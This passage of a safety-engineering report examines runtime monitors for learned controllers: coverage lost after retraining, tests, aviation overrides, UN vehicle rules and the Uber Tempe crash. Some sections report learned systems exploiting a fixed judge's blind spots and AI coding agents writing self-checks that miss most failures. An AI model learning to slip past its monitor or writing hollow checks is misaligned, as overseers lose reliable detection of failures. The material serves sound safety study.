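Suppose a fleet's primary makes 100 dangerous errors per million kilometres, and the monitor catches 90 of them. The developer then retrains the primary but leaves the monitor unchanged. The new primary makes only 20 dangerous errors over the same distance, but the monitor catches only 5 of them. The vehicle is now less safe because the number of missed errors has risen from 10 to 15, even though the primary makes fewer errors. A developer who assumed that the monitor still caught 90% of dangerous errors would have expected it to miss only 2.

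The effect of retraining depends on which errors it removes and whether it adds any:

| Per million km | Errors made | Caught | Missed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| After, if caught and missed errors shrink equally | 20 | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| After, if only caught errors disappear | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| After, in the example | 20 | 5 | 15 | 25% |

Coverage can therefore fall from 90% to 50% without making the vehicle less safe. The example is worse because the monitor missed 10 errors before retraining and 15 after, so at least 5 of the misses must be new. The new primary may fail in situations the old one handled correctly, or fail differently in situations where the monitor used to catch the error.

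Retrained networks make new errors. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses the term "negative flip" for an input that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, and notes that even confident correct answers can flip. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often negative flips happen. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) compares two updates that change accuracy by the same amount, but one has negative flips on 1 sample in 10 and the other on 3 in 10.

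Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, argue that a monitor's coverage can be defined only by assuming a particular primary or a mix of possible ones. In their example, a program calculates the sine of *x*, and a checker raises an alarm if the result is above 1 or clearly larger than *x*. For *x* = 1, the right answer is about 0.84. The checker catches the error if a bug makes the program return 1.3, but misses it if a new version returns 0.2 instead. Its coverage could therefore be 100% with one version and 0% with the next. Popov and Strigini conclude that an improvement is certain to help only if it corrects some failures and causes no new ones.

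### A simulated car that became less safe

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether further training of the primary changes what the monitor must catch, using the CARLA driving simulator. The primary was a single network trained to drive by reinforcement learning. The monitor was a conventional program with its own lidar. It tracked objects over two consecutive measurements, estimated their relative speed, and braked when the car came too close to an object to stop comfortably in time. The team saved five versions of the primary during training and paired each with the same monitor.

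Each version drove 2,400 trips, one for every combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random variations. It first drove each trip without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The team then replayed the recorded commands with the monitor on, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. Coverage was the share of crashes that the braking prevented.

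The most important comparison is between versions 2 and 5:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, version 2 → 5 | Coverage, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

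Averaged over the four traffic levels, version 5 crashed 31% less often than version 2 when both ran without the monitor, but 13% more often when both ran with it. A developer who reused the monitor coverage measured with version 2 would have underestimated version 5's crash rate by 39%.

Each version had at most 600 crashes at each traffic level, so the small increase in default traffic could easily be chance. The drop in average coverage, from about 75% to 58%, is too large to be chance.

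Of the ten possible pairs of versions, only versions 2 and 5 showed this reversal, in which the safer primary gave the less safe vehicle on average. But versions 3 and 4 both drove worse than version 2, so a developer who released only improvements would have gone straight from version 2 to version 5.

Even version 5 crashed about every 3.4 km on its own in default traffic, and Terrosi and colleagues present their figures as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate for real cars. The replay method also excludes crashes that the monitor might cause, for example by braking in front of another car. That risk may also change with training, since the monitor's false-alarm rate at the two levels with extra vehicles rose from 0.4% of time steps for version 1 to 0.8% for version 5.

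### The failures that training leaves behind

The car study doesn't show which kinds of crash the monitor stopped catching. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces a change in what its monitor caught to a visible cause. The study simulated a robot arm that had to put a small cube into a tray. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, used a low front camera's view of the final scene to judge whether the arm had succeeded.

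In each round of training, the arm made 100 attempts with varying settings, such as the height at which it released the cube. The simulator determined which attempts had really succeeded, and a program fitted new settings to those. The judge's verdicts did not affect training, and the judge stayed the same throughout.

Guan and colleagues concentrated on "hovers", failures in which the gripper is still holding the cube above the tray floor. They ran the experiment 20 times and pooled five rounds from each run:

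| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Hovers, as a share of all attempts | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the judge accepted as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers, as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Hovers below the tray's rim | 31.3% | 52.6% |

The camera can see the gap beneath the cube when the arm holds it above the tray's rim, but the tray can hide the gap when the cube is lower. The judge accepted 86% of the untrained arm's low hovers and 6% of its high ones, compared with 90% and 5% for the trained arm, so it was about as good as before on each kind. Training had removed more of the high hovers, which the judge usually caught, than the low ones. Applying the judge's old acceptance rates to the new mix of hovers gives a miss rate of 48%, close to the observed 49% for high and low hovers combined.

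Unlike the car, this system became safer overall. The number of hovers fell to about a ninth, which far outweighed the higher miss rate.

An earlier test did not reveal the problem because all its hovers for this task and camera were above the rim. The judge accepted none of them, so the team classified the combination as having no blind spot. When the team later tested both heights in the same 40 scenes, the judge accepted none of the 160 high hovers and 148 of the 160 low ones.

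Some of the shift comes from the way the arm learned. In a control experiment, the program fitted its settings to all attempts, including failures. The success rate stayed at 67%, but accepted hovers rose from 5.0% to 7.2% of attempts. An update that leaves the primary's success rate unchanged can therefore increase misses by almost half. The program also used the same height settings whether or not the arm released the cube, so learning to release it lower probably lowered the remaining hovers too. A neural network might not behave this way.

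Terrosi and colleagues asked whether training a primary on its monitor's alarms would reduce coverage further. Guan and colleagues tested something similar by letting a judge choose the attempts from which the arm learned. In one setting, an older and smaller judge often accepted attempts that left the cube behind the tray, and after training 15.4% of attempts ended with the cube there. When the team shuffled the judge's verdicts among the successes and among the failures, keeping the number of mistakes in each round the same, the figure was only 1.2%. The arm had learned from the particular failures that the judge accepted. The difference was clear in only four of eight settings, but it is a reason not to use the same monitor both to train the primary and to protect against it.

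### Checks written by self-improving agents

If retraining can make a fixed monitor outdated, a developer might let an AI system update the checks along with the primary. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) studied AI agents that write a program for a task, improve it over repeated trials and then leave it to run unattended. The agents' instructions were to include checks on whatever the program's rules relied on.

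One of the tasks was Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers. The coding agent Codex wrote 20 programs with checks. Cao and colleagues then made 16 changes to the game's rules, taken from separate AI sessions that had seen neither the programs nor their results. A program failed if it kept less than half its normal score over ten episodes. A detector missed the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of those episodes.

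There were 111 failures. The team compared the programs' own checks with two outside detectors. One was a simple rule that raised an alarm when rescues fell below half their usual number. The other was a general monitor that had learned the normal ranges of the game's recorded variables from 20 ordinary episodes.

| Detector | Failures missed | Alarms when the program still worked despite a change |
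|---|---|---|
| The program's own checks | 59% | 23% |
| Rule on the number of rescues | 5% | 7% |
| General monitor | 3% | 67% |

In one case, a program checked that the number of divers on board a submarine rose by one each time the submarine reached a diver. A change then made the divers swim away, so the submarine never reached one. The check never produced a result, and rescues fell to zero without an alarm.

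The agents kept a new version only if it performed the task better, so nothing in the process rewarded good checks. When the instructions for a new set of programs explained that only a failed check would call the agent back, Codex's checks missed 6% of failures instead of 69%. All of these programs checked that rescues kept happening, which none of the others did. In another task, three weaker models given the same explanation still missed most failures.

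These results apply only partly to vehicles. The failures came from changes to the game, not to the program, so the 59% does not measure how retraining affects coverage. Cao and colleagues did compare successive versions, in a task of managing computing capacity, and the checks' miss rate fell from 95% to 79% and then 64%. However, the agent could revise the checks in each round, whereas the monitors in the other two studies were fixed.

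Alarms are also easier to use in a game. An alarm after a failed episode still lets the agent repair the program for the next one, but a car needs the alarm before it hits the pallet. A rule on the number of rescues resembles a rule that counts crashes. The general monitor would be impractical for triggering the brakes because it also reacted to most harmless changes. The result about incentives is easier to apply to cars. If a carmaker selects new versions by driving performance alone, its selection process does nothing to preserve the monitor's coverage.

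### Whether coverage usually falls

Coverage is likely to fall after retraining. Each time the monitor intervenes, the developer gets a recorded example of a possible error, but an error that the monitor misses may leave no record unless it leads to a crash. If developers train mainly on the recorded interventions, they will mostly remove errors that the monitor already catches. Coverage then falls even if the number of misses stays the same, as in the third row of the opening table.

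Shared tests can have a similar effect. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, analysed two programs that back each other up. Suppose both fail in fog until testing exposes the fault and engineers fix it, and half of all possible test sets include fog. With separate test sets, both programs still fail in fog with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. With one shared set, the probability is ½, because either both programs meet fog in testing or neither does. Their general formula for a given situation, when both programs come from the same development process, is

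ζ² + Var(ξ),

where ζ is the average probability that a tested program still fails there, and Var(ξ) is how much that probability varies between test sets. In the fog example this is ¼ + ¼. A carmaker that trains the primary and tunes the monitor on the same scenarios risks this kind of correlated failure.

Their model assumes that repairs never introduce new faults, so testing can't make the pair less safe. Retraining a network, however, can introduce new faults. Evidence of an actual increase in misses is limited to one pair of versions of an immature simulated car and the robot arm's control experiment, in which the primary had not improved. Neither study shows how often such an increase would occur in a mature vehicle, but a safety case can't assume that it won't.

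A proof of the switching rule still holds after the primary is retrained, because it covers any command the primary might give. If the lidar monitor was certain to detect a tall box on a clear day, it still is. But retraining can change the share of the primary's errors that fall outside the proof's conditions. A network that learns to recognise tall boxes but still misses low ones in fog will make fewer errors, but a larger share of them will be ones the lidar monitor may miss.

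### Retesting after an update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to assess the primary and the monitor together after every change to the primary. Testing the monitor on the old primary's errors is not enough, because the new primary may no longer make them. A practical first step is to run both versions of the primary through the same scenarios and test the monitor on the dangerous errors that only the new one makes, which can quickly reveal new misses. Measuring the monitor's coverage then requires a representative sample of all the new primary's errors, including those it shares with the old one.

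The results should include both the miss rate and the number of misses per kilometre or per attempt. The robot arm's miss rate rose from 31% to 50% while its number of misses fell by more than 80%, so reporting only the rate would make a much safer system look worse. Reporting only the number of misses would hide the judge's inability to recognise low hovers, which could become serious if a later update made low hovers more common. Guan and colleagues also recommend reporting the underlying counts and keeping test cases close to the boundary between success and failure, such as cubes held just below the rim.

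Better primaries make these measurements slower. The old primary in the opening example would take about 3 million kilometres to produce the 299 errors needed to support a limit of 1 miss in 100, and the new one would take 15 million. Comparing the absolute numbers of misses also takes a long time. After a million kilometres with each version, the expected difference between 10 and 15 misses is only about one standard deviation, so chance could easily hide it. Reaching two standard deviations takes four million kilometres with each version.

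Fault injection is faster, but the injected errors have to match those of the new primary. Popov and Strigini contrast two uses of it. To test a computer's protection against cosmic rays, engineers can expose it to stronger radiation of the same kind, which produces the same mix of faults more quickly. For software design faults, engineers have no comparable reason to believe that the injected mix is right. Injecting errors modelled on the old primary will tend to reproduce the old coverage.

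Driving records from before the update can replace only part of the new testing. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, 1,000 earlier scenarios without a failure replace about 120 new ones, given 90% confidence that the new conditions are no worse. The calculation covers a change of environment, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. To apply it to a retrained primary, an assessor would need similar confidence that the whole vehicle is no worse. Version 5 of the simulated car shows that a better primary is not enough to justify that confidence.

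Some updates also require changes to the monitor. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor whose safety function is learned and depends on the primary's behaviour, so an update may mean retraining both. Even a monitor that accounts for any command the primary might issue relies on a model of the vehicle. In the simulations of *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026), an outdated monitor allowed collisions, mainly when the vehicle had become heavier or its brakes weaker. Updating the monitor's parameters eliminated the collisions, but with weaker brakes it had to intervene more often.

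## Flight tests, track tests and official test requirements

The most developed automatic override in everyday service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fielding on its F-16 fighters in 2014. It takes over when a working aircraft is about to fly into the ground. This can happen, for example, when the g-forces of a hard turn leave the pilot disoriented or unconscious. Because Auto GCAS backs up a human pilot rather than a learned component, its engineers don't have to deal with a primary controller that is retrained every few months.

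The F-16's collision-avoidance system compares digital terrain data with the aircraft's position and velocity (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If it predicts a crash, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up at 5 G. The pilot then has control again.

### Waiting until the last safe moment

An override that acts early leaves more room to recover but interferes with pilots who fly low on purpose. To find out how late it could act, the developers had pilots dive at the ground at many dive and bank angles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds. The developers therefore set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is too late for the pilot to recover unaided but early enough for a computer.

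These times only make sense if they are measured to the last moment at which a pull-up still works, not to the impact. Suppose a jet dives at 30° with its wings level at 200 m/s, losing 100 m of height per second. About one of the five Gs offsets gravity, and the other four bend the flight path into a circle with a radius of 200² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,020 m. Levelling off takes 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 m of height. With half a second of reaction time left, the system would take over at 187 m, whereas a pilot who keeps a margin of 1.5 seconds would start to pull up at 287 m.

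The trigger works because of the gap between the two heights. A pilot who is awake and knows where the ground is will normally have pulled up before reaching 187 m, so if the aircraft is still diving at that height, the pilot probably isn't going to react. The system can infer this without measuring anything about the pilot.

### Needless activations and the service record

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing needless activations above recovering the aircraft. The developers determined what counts as needless partly by using a version of the recovery that the pilot triggers manually.

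Some needless activations still occurred in service. A pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, recalled three in 1,000 flying hours in one squadron. Even if that count is exact, the true rate could be as high as one in about 130 hours, at 95% confidence. The same pilot reported many early complaints about activations during strafing, in which a pilot dives at a ground target to fire the gun. Slow, shallow dives and very fast, steep ones came close enough to the limit to trigger the system.

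The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, in an undated count. Air Combat Command describes one of these cases, in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G and the aircraft fell below 4,400 feet within seconds. The aircraft was less than four seconds from the ground when it rolled upright, climbed at 5 G and levelled off.

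The 11 saves are strong evidence that the complete handoff works on real aircraft, in demands that nobody staged. They are much weaker evidence of how often it works, partly because a list of saves leaves out any crash the system failed to prevent. Even if the 11 saves were the only demands and the system missed none, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than 24% of demands. AFRL also states that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Confirming that from service records alone, with the same confidence, would take 149 demands without a miss, so the figure has to rest on other evidence.

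Demands are rare even in a large fleet. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites a forecast that the system will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the service life of the F-35. With more than 3,200 aircraft planned, that is roughly one prevented collision for every 120 aircraft.

### How far the result carries over to a learned primary

Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out, and the primary controller it guards is a human pilot. But a disoriented pilot can be as confidently wrong as a neural network. A pilot who believes the aircraft is climbing will show no hesitation while diving, and Auto GCAS still intervenes because it relies on terrain data and the aircraft's motion. This part of the result should carry over to a learned controller that dives by mistake.

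The low rate of false alarms may not hold with a network in control, because it depends on the 1.5 seconds that human pilots like to keep in reserve. A network trained to fly as low as possible may not keep this reserve, and it could fly safely at a height where the system would intervene as if the pilot had passed out. The developers would have to repeat the test dives with the network in control, and do so again after any retraining that changed how it flies.

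Returning control to a human pilot is also safer than returning it to a network. A pilot who regains consciousness sees the ground and doesn't resume the dive, but a network given the same inputs might.

The largest difference is that a car's monitor has to perceive hazards that nobody can map in advance, such as a pallet that fell off a lorry ten minutes ago. Auto GCAS can use stored terrain data because hills don't move and the Air Force can survey them beforehand. Its record therefore supports automatic overrides for hazards that a trusted source has already located, but provides little evidence about a car that has to find the hazard itself.

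### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified for testing experimental flight controls. In late 2022 the Air Force and DARPA, the US defence research agency, began letting machine-learning programs fly it. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, a safety system dating from the late 1990s monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot.

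The engineers left this core unchanged when they added the learned controllers. Bill Gray, the test school's chief test pilot, said this let every flight count as low risk, no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16. He also said that after a trip, "things still look like they're going bad initially", and then they slowly improve. A safety pilot has to wait for that improvement without making the situation worse.

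The programme led to mock dogfights between the X-62A and a crewed F-16 in 2023. Edwards Air Force Base reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. In I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, a programme official reports no major issues in the first flights but some differences from the simulations.

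These figures show that learned controllers can fly a fighter inside a conventional safety system. They don't include the number of safety trips, so they can't show how often the monitor was needed or whether it acted in time. The flights also can't be treated as 21 trials of one system, because the software kept changing between them. The limits concern the aircraft's own flight envelope, so a learned controller that misjudged the other aircraft's position could fly towards it while staying within all the limits on speed and g-force.

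The tests have continued, and The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that test pilots fly along to disengage the software if necessary. Aerospace Testing International describes a later upgrade campaign that added an outside developer's controller and stricter rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits its user sets.

### Deliberately unsafe commands

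The clearest published result from the X-62A comes from flights with a human pilot as the primary controller. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested an override that mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. The override repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state to check that the aircraft can still recover.

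The aircraft follows the pilot's command when a number λ is 0, the backup manoeuvre when λ is 1, and a blend of the two in between. If the aircraft must stay above 1,000 m and the lowest point of the simulated manoeuvre is 1,400 m, the pilot keeps full control. As the dive continues and that low point approaches 1,000 m, λ rises and the aircraft begins to level off. Control shifts gradually, which avoids the abruptness of a safety trip.

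Over five flights, Singletary and colleagues ran 14 scenarios with limits on g-force, altitude, position or combinations of these. The override enforced all the limits, including in scenarios where the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

A pilot trying to break a limit is a good substitute for a learned controller that gives confidently wrong commands, because the override doesn't rely on either one's commands being safe. The test doesn't cover wrong perception, since the override had the aircraft's true altitude and position to within ordinary measurement error. Even if the scenarios are independent, the miss rate after fourteen successes could still be as high as about 19%, at 95% confidence.

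A flight test plan for a neural network shows another way to create demands. The network flies a wingman aircraft near a lead aircraft, and a monitor prevents collisions and keeps the wingman inside a permitted area. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) applies the hazard analysis method in its title to this plan. The testers would fly some of the monitor's tests with a scripted controller in place of the network. A script can steer toward the other aircraft on schedule, which a well-trained network might never do. These flights would test the switch and the fallback, but with errors written into the script rather than errors made by the network. The plan also requires the human pilots to take over and end the test if anything happens outside the foreseeable conditions.

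Small aircraft make such tests cheaper. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used quadrotors to reproduce the paths of a spacecraft flown around another spacecraft by a trained neural network. In six of the experiments, the quadrotor followed a path that the simulator had calculated, so its own measurements did not affect the network's decisions. Its measured speed was much noisier than the simulated speed. A monitor that uses speed in its trigger would need a larger margin on the real machine to avoid false alarms.

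### What ASTM F3269 asks for

F3269, from the standards body ASTM International, is a voluntary practice for aircraft with functions too complex to verify by the usual methods. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* calls the 2021 edition and its predecessor the first recommendations for certifying runtime assurance. The paper also considers runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify a neural network that controls an aircraft.

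The practice allows the complex function to remain unverified if the parts around it limit what it can do. The monitor, its inputs, the switch and the fallback (called a "recovery function" in the practice) must meet the level of assurance required for the hazard. The monitor must also act early enough for the recovery to succeed after all delays are included. Slagel and colleagues make the same assumptions about timing and the fallback in their proofs.

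The F3269 approach works well for confident errors in control. If a network commands a dive, a simple rule applied to readings from a verified altimeter can detect the error. Errors in perception are harder to catch because the designer needs a trustworthy measurement of whatever the network missed, and the standard can require that measurement even when the designer may have no way to get it. F3269 also covers system design and does not set out a fixed programme of flight tests, so an applicant and the aviation authority still have to agree on which failures to stage.

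### Transition demands under UN Regulation 157

Rules for cars are more specific about the handoff. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on roads that exclude pedestrians and separate oncoming traffic. It entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), the amended text, raises the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h.

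The usual fallback is the driver. The car issues a *transition demand*, a signal that the driver must take over. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre* that ends in a stop.

| Situation | Required response |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as a motorway exit | Transition demand early enough that the car could still stop before the event |
| Unplanned event, such as roadworks or bad weather | Transition demand upon detection |
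| Failure that affects compliance with the rules | Immediate transition demand upon detection |
| Driver doesn't respond | Minimum risk manoeuvre, no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand |
| Severe failure of the system or vehicle | Minimum risk manoeuvre may start at once |
| Imminent collision | Emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary |

The regulation lists a load falling from a truck as an example of an unplanned event, which closely matches the pallet case. But the car only has to issue the demand "upon detection", and a confident error prevents detection. Other paragraphs require the car to stop for a blocked lane, so a car that hit the pallet could still have broken the rules, but they don't require a separate monitor to make it stop.

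A transition demand would also be too slow to deal with a pallet. A car that keeps its speed at 130 km/h travels 361 m in the 10 seconds allowed for the driver to respond. The minimum risk manoeuvre should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², and stopping at that rate takes another 163 m, for a total of 524 m. At 60 km/h the total is about 201 m. Only the emergency manoeuvre can deal with an obstacle that a monitor detects at short range.

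The two manoeuvres have different rules for returning control. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system switches off, the car can't move away without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the engine has been restarted. These rules would stop a car from setting off towards a pallet that its detector still misses. But the pallet would call for an emergency manoeuvre, after which the system continues to operate and the regulation allows for the car driving off again automatically.

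The regulation also requires continuous self-checks. In its example, the system confirms after each start that it has detected at least one object at or beyond its declared range. This can expose a weak or misaligned sensor, but a detector that passes the check by recognising a distant lorry can still miss a pallet.

### Audits of missed detections

Regulation 157 also covers errors that occur without a fault. Its annex on safety audits defines "operational safety" to include hazards from false or missed detection, and the manufacturer's analysis must cover cases where the system misinterprets its surroundings. The approval authority spot-checks selected hazards, examines the manufacturer's test plans and results, and performs or orders tests of the safety concept.

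An authority could use those tests to delete an object from the detector's output and check whether the car still brakes. But the provisions on transition demands and minimum risk manoeuvres concern events and failures that the system detects, and they don't require such a test. A normal track test with an obstacle in the lane is no substitute, because if the primary component detects the obstacle and brakes, the car would pass even with its monitor disconnected.

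### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. There are two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for members of the other treaty, including the United States, and each member starts its own process to adopt it. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains that a country can also decline to adopt the regulation by giving its reasons in writing.

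Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted six months after that, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members object.

Japan's representative described the new rules as relying less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. The requirements are broad. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, quotes the rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision" and notes that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements.

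Assessors run confirmatory tests. According to a European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the scenarios depend on the driving feature, its permitted operating conditions and the safety case. The tests can be virtual, and can be set inside those conditions, at their boundary or outside them. A manufacturer whose safety case discusses missed pallets may therefore face a test with a pallet. An assessor has less reason to think of such a test if the safety case doesn't mention missed pallets.

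The new texts call the fallback's goal a *mitigated risk condition*. In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, on open questions about this condition. The paper discusses reasons for entering it, including collisions, faults, remote shutdown, exits from the permitted operating conditions and failed transitions to a user. A confident error within the permitted conditions does not fall under any of these reasons until it causes a collision. In another paper that month, the United Kingdom identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment.

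Monitoring after sale could fill some of the gap, because manufacturers must report if a vehicle needs to reach a mitigated risk condition and fails. But according to an April 2026 paper by the engineering society SAE, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the draft does not require a report if the vehicle reaches that condition in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. A stop in a fast lane might therefore be recorded as a successful fallback.

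### What physical tests add and why they cover few cases

Physical tests include effects that a model leaves out, such as the slow build-up of brake pressure, tyre slip, sensor noise and missed computing deadlines. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot strayed much further from its path in reality than in simulation. A few physical runs can show that a delay is twice as long as the designer assumed, which may change the fallback trigger for every scenario.

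Flight and track tests can't cover many combinations of speed, weather, obstacle and error, because each run needs a vehicle, a crew and a way to survive a missed handoff, such as a soft target or a safety pilot. Singletary and colleagues flew 14 scenarios in five flights. At that pace, collecting the 299 successes that support a miss rate below 1 in 100 would take about 107 flights. The safety precautions also remove some of the most informative cases, since no one can see whether the monitor would have acted if a pilot takes over early.

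Testers could still include a confident error in a track test at modest cost by placing a soft target in the lane, deleting it from the primary's object list and leaving the monitor's own sensor untouched. The car would have to find the target, decide, brake and stop with its real hardware. Testers could repeat this at a few speeds near the limit and use simulation for the rest. As in simulation, deleting the target would not test errors that both sensors share.

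Some newer cars may have no object list to edit. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group examine end-to-end systems, in which a single network does everything from perception to driving decisions. For such a car, testers would have to alter the sensor data, or replay commands recorded on an empty road, as Bansal and colleagues did in simulation.

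## Crashes and recalls involving automatic fallback

Vehicles on public roads encounter situations that no tester has staged. When one crashes, its recordings can show where the handoff failed, but outsiders learn only what the company, a regulator or an investigator publishes. The public records of three American cases range from a second-by-second account to a few lines in a recall form.

### Tempe, 2018: a late emergency and suppressed braking

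On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car fitted with Uber's driving software hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90, approached at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with a human operator behind the wheel. The timeline below comes from the crash report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

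| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
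| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software never labelled her as one. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It then predicted her path from the new label alone, and the predicted path for a vehicle or bicycle was to follow its lane. The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

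The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. If the emergency persisted, the software braked hard only when that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

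The system relied on the operator to act in an emergency, but gave no alert while it suppressed braking for one second. The operator was looking down towards a phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as one of several contributing factors.

The one-second suppression of braking explains only part of the outcome. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Braking at once would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, because the software's limits prevented the braking from building up quickly enough. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. These rough estimates ignore the chance that a slower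 car would have given the pedestrian time to get clear.

A monitor that braked for any object in the car's path, whatever its label, would also have had very little time to stop the car. When the pedestrian first entered that path, 1.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 28 m away and needed 27 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s². To stop with any margin, the car had to predict that she would keep walking. The lidar monitor of Bansal and colleagues has the same weakness, because its guarantee doesn't cover a person stepping into the road.

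### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could have served as a separate monitor and fallback. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated its system with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 variations, because the slower car gave her time to pass, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. However, Thatcham Research in Britain reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Uber's software recognised the emergency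 only 0.2 seconds after Volvo's system would have braked, which means that much of the difference in outcome came from how each system responded.

The NTSB report gives the software's labels and predicted paths but no confidence values, so it doesn't show whether the software had low confidence. The labels changed repeatedly, so a monitor that checked their consistency could have raised an alarm several seconds before impact. Whether such an alarm is practical depends on how often labels change in ordinary traffic.

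After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking active, stopped discarding an object's earlier positions and removed the one-second delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence that the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph.

### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong fallback

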